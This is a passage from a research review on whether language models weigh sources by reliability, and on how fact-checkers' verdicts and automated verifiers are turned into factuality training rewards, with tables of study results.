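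3. In the second stage, the model read only new definitions, for new aliases and new people, some with each tag. This stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.
4. Finally, they asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered more of these questions correctly when the alias had come with the reliable tag. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well during training, but it made less use of those with the unreliable tag when answering. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant, and it held up over 20 repetitions. The difference was larger when they asked directly who an alias stood for.

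A further experiment made the tags imperfect guides. When each tag was right half the time, how much the model absorbed a definition depended on whether it fitted the answers in the training data, not on its tag. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95% of the time, the tag mattered more than the fit. The model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the training data contained answers that contradicted the false definitions. If a model treated the *Gazette* this way, it could repeat the £40 million figure even after training on the council's accounts.

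Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the cause is how training updates a model. Each piece of text shifts the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, the shift from a definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the shifts from the matching questions, so learning the definition also taught the model some of the answers. The researchers could not establish why the directions were similar.

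On a test that asked for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better with a new tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't explain this. Perhaps the first stage mostly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, and it came to discount the reliable one somewhat too. The new tag's advantage disappeared when they combined the two stages.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (*Taken out of context*, 2023) ran a similar test on the largest version of GPT-3, using 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unattributed description that agreed with one source or the other, showing which was right. Berglund and colleagues then asked the model about the remaining 20.

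| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model repeated TechNews's account |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 75% reliability, the model followed TechNews nearly every time instead of splitting its answers in proportion to the evidence. That is close to the best policy for someone who must give a single answer and knows nothing else, but it means repeating almost all of TechNews's mistakes. This result covers only whether the model could recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get it to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, the results were inconclusive.

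Both studies use synthetic data, and far less of it than pretraining does. Their sources are clearly labeled and contradict each other on short, simple facts. In the experiments on famous people, Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw the effect only in Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, and only when the person's name came last in the definition. They did reproduce it in two simpler settings, a network that reads images of digits and, weakly, a much smaller language model trained from scratch on number puzzles. They also warn that a conspiracy theory with many pages that agree with one another could look like a reliable source.

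### Whether existing models use source reliability

Developers would have less need for ratings if ordinary pretraining already taught models to weigh sources well. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called Learn2Discern to measure how well models do this. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. Then they told it that a named news site gave a different figure, and asked again. They got each figure by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three.

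The 132 news sites covered three levels of popularity and two of reliability. The reliability scores were the merged scores of Lin and colleagues. The main measure was source discernment, or how much more a model changes its answer for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. It is the rank correlation between the site's reliability score and |P₁ − P₂|, the size of the change from the model's first answer (P₁) to its second (P₂), so 0 would mean that reliability made no difference.

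Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. Seven came from OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The others were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Overall source discernment was about 0.03, and the corresponding measure for a site's popularity was 0.07, so the models responded little to either, but more to popularity than to reliability. When two sites of different reliability gave the same figure for the same question, the more reliable one produced the bigger change only 51% or 52% of the time.

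Larger and newer models did no better on this measure, but they were better at truth discernment, the tendency to move further toward a suggested figure when it is closer to the truth than the model's first answer.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 |

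Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model spot an implausible number, but that judging a source takes specific knowledge the model may not have learned in training.

The design makes the models look a little worse than they are. In about 48% of trials the model kept its first answer, often because that answer was right, so the source couldn't affect how far the answer moved. The models also learned what the site had said from a user, whom they could reasonably doubt. But GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini gave similar results when the prompt stated that a web search had confirmed the quotation. GPT-5, the most capable model in the set, dates from August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

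A model could fail this test because it misjudges sources or because it doesn't act on its judgements. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before answering again. The models judged the sites moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41 between their ratings and the merged scores. Rating the site first raised source discernment, but only to 0.089. The researchers then measured the changes against each model's own ratings, so that misjudging a site no longer counted against it. The correlation was 0.46, well short of 1, so the models were often failing to use ratings they had just given.

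### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

The SMeL Test of Ahdritz and Kleiman points to the same gap with more extreme sources. Its documents imitated sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica, *The New York Times* and Wikipedia, through Reddit, to 4chan, fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy tracts. The subjects were fictional, so the models could not answer from memory, and every prompt included an instruction to ignore untrustworthy documents. In the first task, only an untrustworthy document contained an answer, and the model was supposed to answer that it didn't know. The second task paired a trustworthy document with a less trustworthy one that contradicted it. In the third, the model had to write a summary without using anything from the less trustworthy document. The ranges below cover the different sources.

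| Model | Errors with only a bad source | Errors when two sources conflicted | Summaries that used the worse source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% | 20–79% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–79% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% | 5–67% |

The models could usually pick the better of two conflicting sources, especially o4-mini and o3, which reason at length before answering. When they had only a bad source, nearly all of them repeated it. The scoring on that task is strict and counts any answer other than "I don't know" as an error. Size made little difference within a family of models. Google's Gemma 3, for example, was hardly better with 27 billion parameters than with 4 billion.

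Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning shows one way this happens. While planning a summary about an invented government agency, the model identified one document as fan fiction that should be treated with caution. It then wrote that the agency might run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", a name that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Most models made more errors on real news than on the synthetic pairs. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of somebody's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on the synthetic pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 24%, compared with 9%. Ahdritz and Kleiman think this is because real news articles resemble each other in style. If so, the models had been relying partly on style, which would also help to explain the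 very low scores on Learn2Discern, where the site's name was the only clue.

Models' outputs reflect a good deal of information about well-known news outlets. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models that can read images pictures of news articles that differed only in the outlet name at the top, and asked whether each article came from a credible news source. In one version of Qwen, the relative weights of "yes" and "no" implied a 99.8% chance of "yes" for *The New York Times* and 1% for the *National Enquirer*. Across eight outlets, the model's ranking correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings at 0.88, though it rated the *Daily Mail* too high, at about 81%.

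Liao and Cao also found that the model still answered "yes" when a badly sourced article carried a respected outlet's name, and they treat this as a failure to weigh the evidence. But they asked the model about the source, so the outlet's name should count heavily. The experiment is stronger evidence that the model has learned outlets' reputations than that it puts those reputations ahead of the facts.

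### Stated accuracy and track records

If models know too little about sources, a developer could put the rating in the prompt. This helps only if the model adjusts its answer by the right amount. On a question with four options, suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names option X with probability r if X is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/3 if another option is. Hearing it name X should therefore multiply the odds that X is correct by

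3r / (1 − r)

For a source that is right 95% of the time, the odds should rise 57-fold. At 25%, which is no better than chance, they shouldn't change. At 5%, they should fall to about a sixth.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared this rule with the behaviour of two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. Raising the source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 360, but it typically multiplied them by 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was never right. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the odds of that answer still rose by about half. The models did move strongly away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong.

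Guo and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is part of the cause. They trained a small artificial model with equal rewards for following an informative source and a useless one, and it learned to follow both. They couldn't check this explanation against the real models' training. If it is right, a developer who rewards a model for agreeing with highly rated outlets might also be teaching it to agree with whatever it reads. They sampled each question hundreds of times, which limited them to models with two to four billion parameters. Larger models may use stated accuracy better.

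Some larger models make good use of a visible track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), Guan described an imaginary village where two people forecast the level of the river. According to a log, one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Guan then asked six models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely various statements were to be true when one person or the other had made them. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

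On new river forecasts, all six models gave more weight to the forecaster with the better record, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. Five also did so, by 18 to 30 points, on claims about the natural causes of village events, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever, but Llama barely did. When the forecasters blamed spirits for the same events, the better record added at most 5.8 points. This could be partly because the models assigned spirits almost no probability to begin with, so Guan repeated the test in a version of the village where spirits exist. The gap between natural and spiritual claims remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen.

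Most of these models treated a source as reliable on some subjects but not others, which a single score for a whole outlet cannot capture. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the scores they used. Their example is Drugs.com, which is more credible about drugs than about films, and they add that nobody has large-scale ratings of sources by type of claim.

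## The case for rating claims

Truth is a property of statements, so only claim ratings can identify a true story in a poor outlet or a false one in a good outlet. Suppose a hoax site correctly copies the cost of a bypass, £48 million, from the council's accounts, while the *Harbour Gazette* misreports it as £40 million. Labels based on the source would mark the hoax site's figure false and the *Gazette*'s true, and a model trained on them would learn the wrong cost. Better source scores wouldn't help, because the *Gazette* is the better publication.

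*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument against judging articles by their publisher. It adds that trust in a publisher depends heavily on familiarity, which is unfair to accurate outlets that are new or specialised.

A verdict also applies wherever the claim appears, which matters because false claims spread. Once a checker has established the cost of the bypass, the figure of £40 million can be marked wrong in the *Gazette*, on a blog that copied it and in a model's answer. *Lost in translation* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examined about 250,000 fact-checks in 95 languages and found that a third of repeated claims had crossed from one language to another.

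*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) describes labels on individual statements as more accurate than labels on publishers, but too expensive to collect on a large scale.

### How a fact-check becomes data

*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) divides a professional fact-check into three steps: choosing a claim, gathering evidence and judging the claim against it. The checker then usually publishes a report explaining the verdict. PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, looks for important, seemingly misleading claims that it can verify and that people are likely to repeat. In the bypass case, a checker might ask the reporter where the £40 million figure came from, read the council's accounts and find out whether both figures include the price of the land.

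The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) requires organisations that sign its code to disclose their methods, funding and ownership, and to document each check well enough for someone else to replicate it, according to its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026). A reader who doubts a verdict can therefore examine the evidence.

Many fact-checkers also publish their verdicts in a form that programs can read, called ClaimReview. They add a short piece of code to an article's web page, with fields for the claim, the verdict, and details such as the date. An Indian fact-checker's entry, for example, pairs the claim that scribbling on banknotes makes them invalid with the verdict "False". According to Poynter (2025), fact-checkers have tagged more than 250,000 articles this way since a small group developed the idea in 2015. The data need some cleaning, because Quelle and colleagues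 found that fact-checkers sometimes left fields empty or omitted the code.

Google used ClaimReview to highlight fact-checks in its search results until mid-2025, when it began phasing the feature out to simplify the page. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* cites reports to the European Commission that people in the EU saw fact-checks more than 120 million times in six months of 2024. The ClaimReview code is open, so fact-checkers can keep using it and AI developers can still collect the verdicts.

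### What the labels look like in bulk

Bashlovkina and colleagues at Google used ClaimReview entries to build FactCheckQA, a test of trusted source alignment. They took English-language claims from IFCN-certified fact-checkers and removed any that a reader could not judge from the text alone, such as claims about what a video shows. They then used simple rules to sort the verdicts into three groups, counting any verdict that contained the word "scam", for example, as false.

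| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False | 12,515 | 60% |
| True | 1,710 | 8% |
| Neither | 6,646 | 32% |

The last group includes satire, mixtures of true and false, statements that used to be true, and attempts to mislead without lying. A developer who wants a simple true-or-false signal has to discard this group, which is nearly a third of the fact-checkers' work.

The share of true claims is low because fact-checkers look for statements that people might doubt. The share also varies between fact-checkers. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found that 29% of articles by the American fact-checker Snopes rated a claim true or mostly true, compared with 11% of PolitiFact's.

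Among the claims labelled true or false, 88% are false, so a model can score 88% by answering "false" every time. Bashlovkina and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true claims the model accepts and the share of false claims it rejects. By this measure, answering "false" every time scores only 50%. They tested three sizes of PaLM-2, a now-outdated Google model from 2023. The results show how much the choice of measure matters. The ordinary accuracy below is calculated from the two shares and the number of claims with each label.

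| PaLM-2 size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 85% | 51% |
| S | 67% | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| L | 83% | 77% | 78% | 80% |

On ordinary accuracy the smallest model comes first, even though it rejected nearly every true claim.

Anyone who trains a model on such labels faces the same imbalance. A model that learned these proportions would assign a 12% chance of being true to any claim it had no information about. If nine in ten statements in ordinary text are true, that understates the odds by a factor of about 66. The developer could correct for this by giving each true claim about 66 times the weight of a false one. But the true claims would still be unrepresentative, because each was doubtful enough for a fact-checker to investigate. The training data would include few of the undisputed statements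 that make up most of what people write.

Adding ordinary true statements from elsewhere can give the model a shortcut. According to Thibault and colleagues, CoAID, a dataset about Covid-19, takes its false claims from experts' checks but labels claims true because they come from reliable sources. A model could learn to recognise the two collections instead of learning which claims are true. Thibault and colleagues tested 26 datasets for such shortcuts by training a simple program on only the 40 most common words in each, and flagged four. In one of the four, TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that named a politician was labelled false unless it mentioned Donald Trump, and tweets containing the word "vaccines" were consistently labelled false.

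Claims also lose information when taken out of context. "Both female prime ministers have been Conservatives" was true in Britain in 2019 but false by 2023, so Bashlovkina and colleagues put the date and country before each question. Other losses are harder to repair. PolitiFact marked one statement false because it accompanied a fake video, although the words alone were true. Thibault and colleagues had two people review 100 claims from a PolitiFact dataset where GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had disagreed with the label. Both reviewers judged the model's reasoning valid in 55 cases. Training on those labels would have penalised the model for sound answers.

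A model that can recognise a false claim may still repeat it. The S version of PaLM-2 rejected 77% of false claims when asked directly whether they were true. When Bashlovkina and colleagues stated a false claim and asked for a short article about it, the model went along with the claim about 90% of the time. A developer who wants a truthful model therefore has to train it on what it writes, as well as on true-or-false questions.

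### How often fact-checkers agree

If fact-checkers often reached different verdicts on the same claim, a model trained on those verdicts would learn little about truth. Several researchers have looked for claims that more than one organisation checked.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 American presidential election. Lee and colleagues compared PolitiFact with Snopes on claims of all kinds from 2016 to 2022. Altuncu and colleagues describe Lelo's study of five Brazilian fact-checkers during the country's 2022 election.

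| Study | Claims checked more than once | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lim | 77 | 64% |
| Lelo | 142 | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 | 70% |

Lee and colleagues went through the 228 disagreements between Snopes and PolitiFact by hand. In 98 cases, the ratings differed because Snopes has more categories, such as "Miscaptioned". In 59, the two organisations had focused on different aspects of the claim, and in 57 the claims were not quite the same. For example, the matching program had paired a claim that five people died during the Capitol riot with a claim that only one did. Another 13 were due to timing, when Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact called it false. That left one real contradiction, over whether Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship.

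One contradiction in 749 is impressive, but Lee and colleagues got that result by reading carefully, which a developer who downloads the labels won't have done. Even after they merged "mostly false" with "false" and "mostly true" with "true", 26% of the pairs differed. They examined only the disagreements by hand, so some of the apparent agreements may also be between different claims.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in statements Trump made as president. PolitiFact and the *Post* almost never disagreed about whether a statement was false, but their ratings of how false it was correlated at only 0.45. The *Post*'s database contained only false and misleading statements, which limited how often the two could disagree. Still, only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true appeared in the database.

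These comparisons probably overstate how much fact-checkers agree, because fact-checkers can skip claims that are too hard to settle. Allen and colleagues removed that option by having three professional fact-checkers rate the same 207 articles, which Facebook's systems had selected for checking. All three chose the same category for 49% of the articles, and two of the three agreed on another 42%. The accuracy scores they gave correlated at 0.62 on average, and at 0.56 for political articles. An article is harder to rate than a single claim, so these figures may understate agreement on claims, but they still suggest that a developer should collect more than one verdict wherever possible.

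### How much they cover

Most claims get at most one verdict. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 claims checked by 39 organisations that publish in English, and only 6% of the claims overlapped with another organisation's. Quelle and colleagues found that 11.7% of claims across all languages were checked more than once.

Several organisations often check the same prominent story. In the sample used by *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024), only 22% of false narratives had been checked by just one organisation. Fact-checkers had converged on the best-known stories and those that were easiest to debunk. Developers can therefore get several opinions on a famous hoax, whose corrections probably already appear many times in a model's training data, but they can seldom get several on an obscure claim.

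Fact-checkers also publish few verdicts in total. At their busiest, those in Quelle and colleagues' collection published about 7,000 checks a month, a rate of 84,000 a year. That is less than half the 180,000 checkable claims that one regional newspaper can print in a year. Searches for existing verdicts often fail. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?* (2024) reports that Google's fact-check search engine returned nothing for 84% of 1,000 claims known to be false.

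Human capacity to fact-check claims is shrinking. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 closed. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after its long-time author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025.

Much of the money for fact-checking had come from technology platforms. In early 2025, nearly 160 projects, about a third of the world's fact-checking projects, took part in Meta's programme, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). Meta ended the programme in the United States that year but kept it running elsewhere. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey of 141 organisations, Meta supplied an average of 34% of revenue in 2025, down from 46% the year before, and TikTok's share fell from 12% to 5%.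 About 76% of the organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and 38% had cut staff. They also covered fewer subjects, with the share checking claims about climate science, for example, falling from 75% to 56%.

AI companies have not replaced the platforms as customers. Only 2.9% of the organisations surveyed had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, while 63% let AI companies' crawlers copy their sites. Developers can often get existing verdicts free, but that doesn't fund new ones. This is one reason for the interest in automated verifiers.

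### Verdicts from the crowd

Laypeople can also supply labels. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the same 207 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. They averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When people could see the publisher's name, the average of eight ratings correlated at 0.58 with the average of the three professionals' ratings, and the average of 22 correlated at 0.66.

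Allen and colleagues compare these figures with the correlation of 0.62 between individual professionals. This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because its ratings were correlated with the average of three professionals, which contains less random error than one person's rating. If all the professionals agreed with one another equally well, a fourth professional's ratings should correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.72. The crowd came close to that, which is remarkable because its members did no research. But they could only judge whether a story sounded plausible, and they would have had no way of knowing what the bypass cost.

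Social media companies have moved from professional fact-checkers to volunteers. In Community Notes, the system on X, users write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a similar system in January 2025 and accused fact-checkers of political bias (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). Allen and colleagues' results don't directly apply to these systems, because they assigned articles to people at random, whereas volunteers choose what to correct. They also warn that open systems of user reports are vulnerable to organised groups.

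### Whether a claim check depends on trusted sources

The main objection to claim ratings is that a checker has to trust some source. A checker who uses the council's accounts to fault the *Gazette* has to believe those accounts. One could say that the checker has only rated the council above the newspaper, and that every claim rating is implicitly a source rating.

Researchers' methods lend this some support. Bashlovkina and colleagues accepted verdicts only from fact-checkers with IFCN certification, so a judgement about sources determined which claim ratings they used. They say the choice of publishers would ideally rest on a consensus rather than one organisation's certificate. Altuncu and colleagues go further and score the credibility of the fact-checkers, so that some verdicts can count for more than others when they conflict.

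Defenders of claim rating reply that trusting a piece of evidence is different from trusting an outlet. The council's accounts are good evidence of what the bypass cost because the council paid the bills. A checker can use them without judging the council's press releases or its reliability on other subjects. A single score for the council would be less useful than this narrower judgement.

A checker can also combine sources. Suppose that each source is right with probability r on a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. Every source that supports a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by

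r / (1 − r)

If r, the probability that a source is right, is 0.8, each source supporting the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by four. Starting from even odds, one source makes the claim 80% likely to be true, two make it 94% likely and three 98%. The verdict on the claim can therefore be more reliable than any of the sources behind it, which would be impossible if it only repeated a source's rating.

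This works only if the sources haven't copied one another. If the second and third sources took their figure from the first, the probability stays at 80%. Fact-checkers read each other's work, and two verdicts are weaker evidence than they appear if one checker relied on the other. In April 2021, Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it false in an article that cited Snopes.

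Markowitz and colleagues tested whether people can reach the same verdicts without relying on fact-checkers. The four of them separately checked ten statements that PolitiFact and the *Post* had already rated, without using published fact-checks as evidence. They all agreed on eight. On the other two, three of them agreed and the fourth leaned towards "false" but thought the evidence too ambiguous. They concluded that their results supported the published verdicts. Ten statements is very few, and they still had to choose which online sources to believe.

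So the reply shows that a checker doesn't need scores for whole outlets but still needs judgements of reliability. Somebody has to estimate r and decide whether the accounts are genuine and complete. This is fairly easy for public spending, votes and recorded speeches, which usually leave a record anyone can inspect. It is much harder when one party controls the evidence, as NewsGuard found with *China Daily*, or when an event had a single witness. The checker must then rely on the source's track record or, as Snopes did at first with DMX, call the claim unproven.

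## How models are trained on claim checks, and what they learn

Human fact-checkers can't grade every answer a model writes during training, so researchers use verifiers. Suppose a model writes, "The bypass opened in May and cost £40 million. It was worth every penny." Checking that answer and learning from it takes four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, here the opening month and the price. Some systems leave out opinions, such as the last sentence, because nobody can verify them.
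2. A search program looks for evidence about each claim, on the web or in Wikipedia.
3. The verifier compares each claim with the evidence. If the search finds a notice of the opening and the council's accounts, the verifier accepts the month and rejects the price.
4. A program turns the verdicts into a preference or a reward. If the evidence supports S of the answer's T claims, the answer's factual precision is S/T, which is 0.5 here.

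Min and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which measures the factual precision of biographies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two successors from 2024. SAFE covers other subjects and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims but doesn't check whether they are relevant, so true statements that don't answer the question still raise the answer's score.

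Checking is slow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, measured the average cost of scoring one answer:

| Method | Checks run one by one | Checks run in parallel | Searches | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 seconds | 10.6 seconds | 52 | 56,000 |
| VeriScore | 235 seconds | 10.9 seconds | 33 | 336,000 |
| Li and colleagues' own reward | 57 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 0 | 1,500 |

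One published training run with VeriScore used about 4,000 questions, with four answers to each. At these rates, the run would have needed about half a million searches and more than five billion tokens.

Li and colleagues avoid searching during training by checking facts beforehand. The original model answers each question eight times, and the researchers check its claims against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones as a checklist. They also train a small model on the verdicts to estimate whether a claim is true without a search. The preparation takes about 20 hours, and a developer can reuse the results. They acknowledge that the reward depends on the original model's existing knowledge and could reinforce its mistakes.

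### Preference pairs

FactTune, which Tian and colleagues published in 2023, uses FActScore to score a model's own answers and pairs more accurate ones with less accurate ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the more accurate answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a version of this on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. They generated eight answers to each question and paired the two with the largest gap in precision. The two had to be within 10% of each other in length, because the model might otherwise learn to prefer one length. The share of false claims in the model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4%. Fine-tuning on the most accurate of the eight answers, without pairs, reduced it only to 60.9%. Chen and colleagues blame the fixed set of answers, which still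 contained errors and wasn't updated as the model changed.

Reinforcement learning uses fresh answers throughout. In the version that most of this research uses, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward r. Training then makes answer i more or less likely in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

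Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. A separate penalty discourages large changes from the model's original behaviour.

### What a reward pays for

Suppose answer A makes ten claims, of which eight are true, and answer B makes four, all true. B has higher precision (1.0 against 0.8), even though A contains twice as many true statements. A developer who rewards precision alone should therefore expect the model to say less. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model only for the average truthfulness of its claims, its precision on one test rose from 44% to 72%, but its recall, the number of supported facts in an answer relative to a target of 32, fell from 66% to 37%.

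Another option is to give one point for each true claim and subtract e points for every claim, true or false. A then scores 8 − 10e and B scores 4 − 4e. At e = 0.5, A scores higher, 3 to 2. At e = 0.7, B scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0. They tie at e = 2/3, because four of A's six additional claims are true.

If an extra claim has probability p of being true, it changes the expected reward by

p − e

So an extra claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true exceeds e, and a developer can set e to the level of confidence they want. Kalai and colleagues derived the same rule for penalising wrong answers, with k = e/(1 − e). Liu and Wang (2026) use this reward in *Think Through Uncertainty*, with e set to 0.6. At e = 1, no claim can raise the reward, so a model does best by stating only what is certain or nothing at all. In their tests, that setting made the model too cautious.

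*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses VeriScore's counts in a more complicated reward:

r = S/(1 + T) + λ₁ log(1 + S) + λ₂J

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail, with each additional supported claim adding less than the last. J is another language model's judgement of the answer's relevance. The developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. With both weights at zero, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.80. If the two answers are equally relevant, A scores higher than B once λ₁ exceeds about 0.12. According to Amatya and colleagues, the published code sets λ₁ to zero.

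Chen and colleagues propose a simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if the verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts the evidence, and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Answer A (8 of 10 true) | Answer B (4 of 4 true) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| One per true claim, minus 0.5 per claim | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| One per true claim, minus 0.7 per claim | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| VeriScore reward, first term only | 0.73 | 0.80 |
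| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding a claim to an answer can never increase the reward. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with four claims is entirely correct 81% of the time, and one with ten claims 60% of the time. An answer with no claims has no risk of containing a false one. The penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the answers informative. Chen and colleagues compared weights for this penalty and found that the model wrote very short, uninformative answers at 0.001 but not at 0.003.

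### What the all-or-nothing reward changed

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. The last column of the table shows Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
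| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality produced more false claims in long answers, evidently because the judge gave more weight to detail than to accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The VeriScore reward worked nearly as well as the all-or-nothing reward on long answers, but it made the model's answers vaguer, which probably explains the drop on AlpacaEval.

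The all-or-nothing reward cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Nearly all of the net reduction was in false claims, since the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model learned to say that it didn't know, which also earns a reward of 1. It declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When Chen and colleagues made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned when to decline rather than learning new facts.

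The two rewards also treat missing evidence in opposite ways. Suppose the search finds several pages about the bypass, but none gives the price. VeriScore counts the correct figure of £48 million as unsupported, just as it would a false claim, so training on it teaches the model to avoid obscure truths. The all-or-nothing reward does not penalise the wrong figure of £40 million, because nothing contradicts it, so the model learns that obscure falsehoods are safe.

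### Training a model to report its confidence

A model that can tell which of its claims are doubtful could leave those out and keep the rest. Liu and Wang train a model to list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, before it writes the final answer. A program then drops the claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

The first attempt used a single reward for making true claims and giving accurate confidences. It failed, with about 95% of the confidences ending up above 0.9 whether or not the claims were true. As training made more of the claims true, the model could score well by being confident about everything. Training was therefore split into two stages. The first used pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences, and trained the model to prefer the confidences that matched the verdicts. The second used a reward with a penalty for each claim,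 applied only to the words of the claims so that it couldn't disturb the confidences.

With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, precision on biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The model's confidence scores improved less. On the FactBench test, the trained model gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the original model and 50% for guessing.

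*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the labels to the model's reasoning instead. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning, and a program marks the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average precision from 68% to 80%. The model trains on the marked reasoning together with the rewritten answers, so it learns to produce the marks itself and act on them.

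### Whether the gains hold up

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods, including the VeriScore reward, but could not fully match the published results for any of them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested all the versions in the same way.

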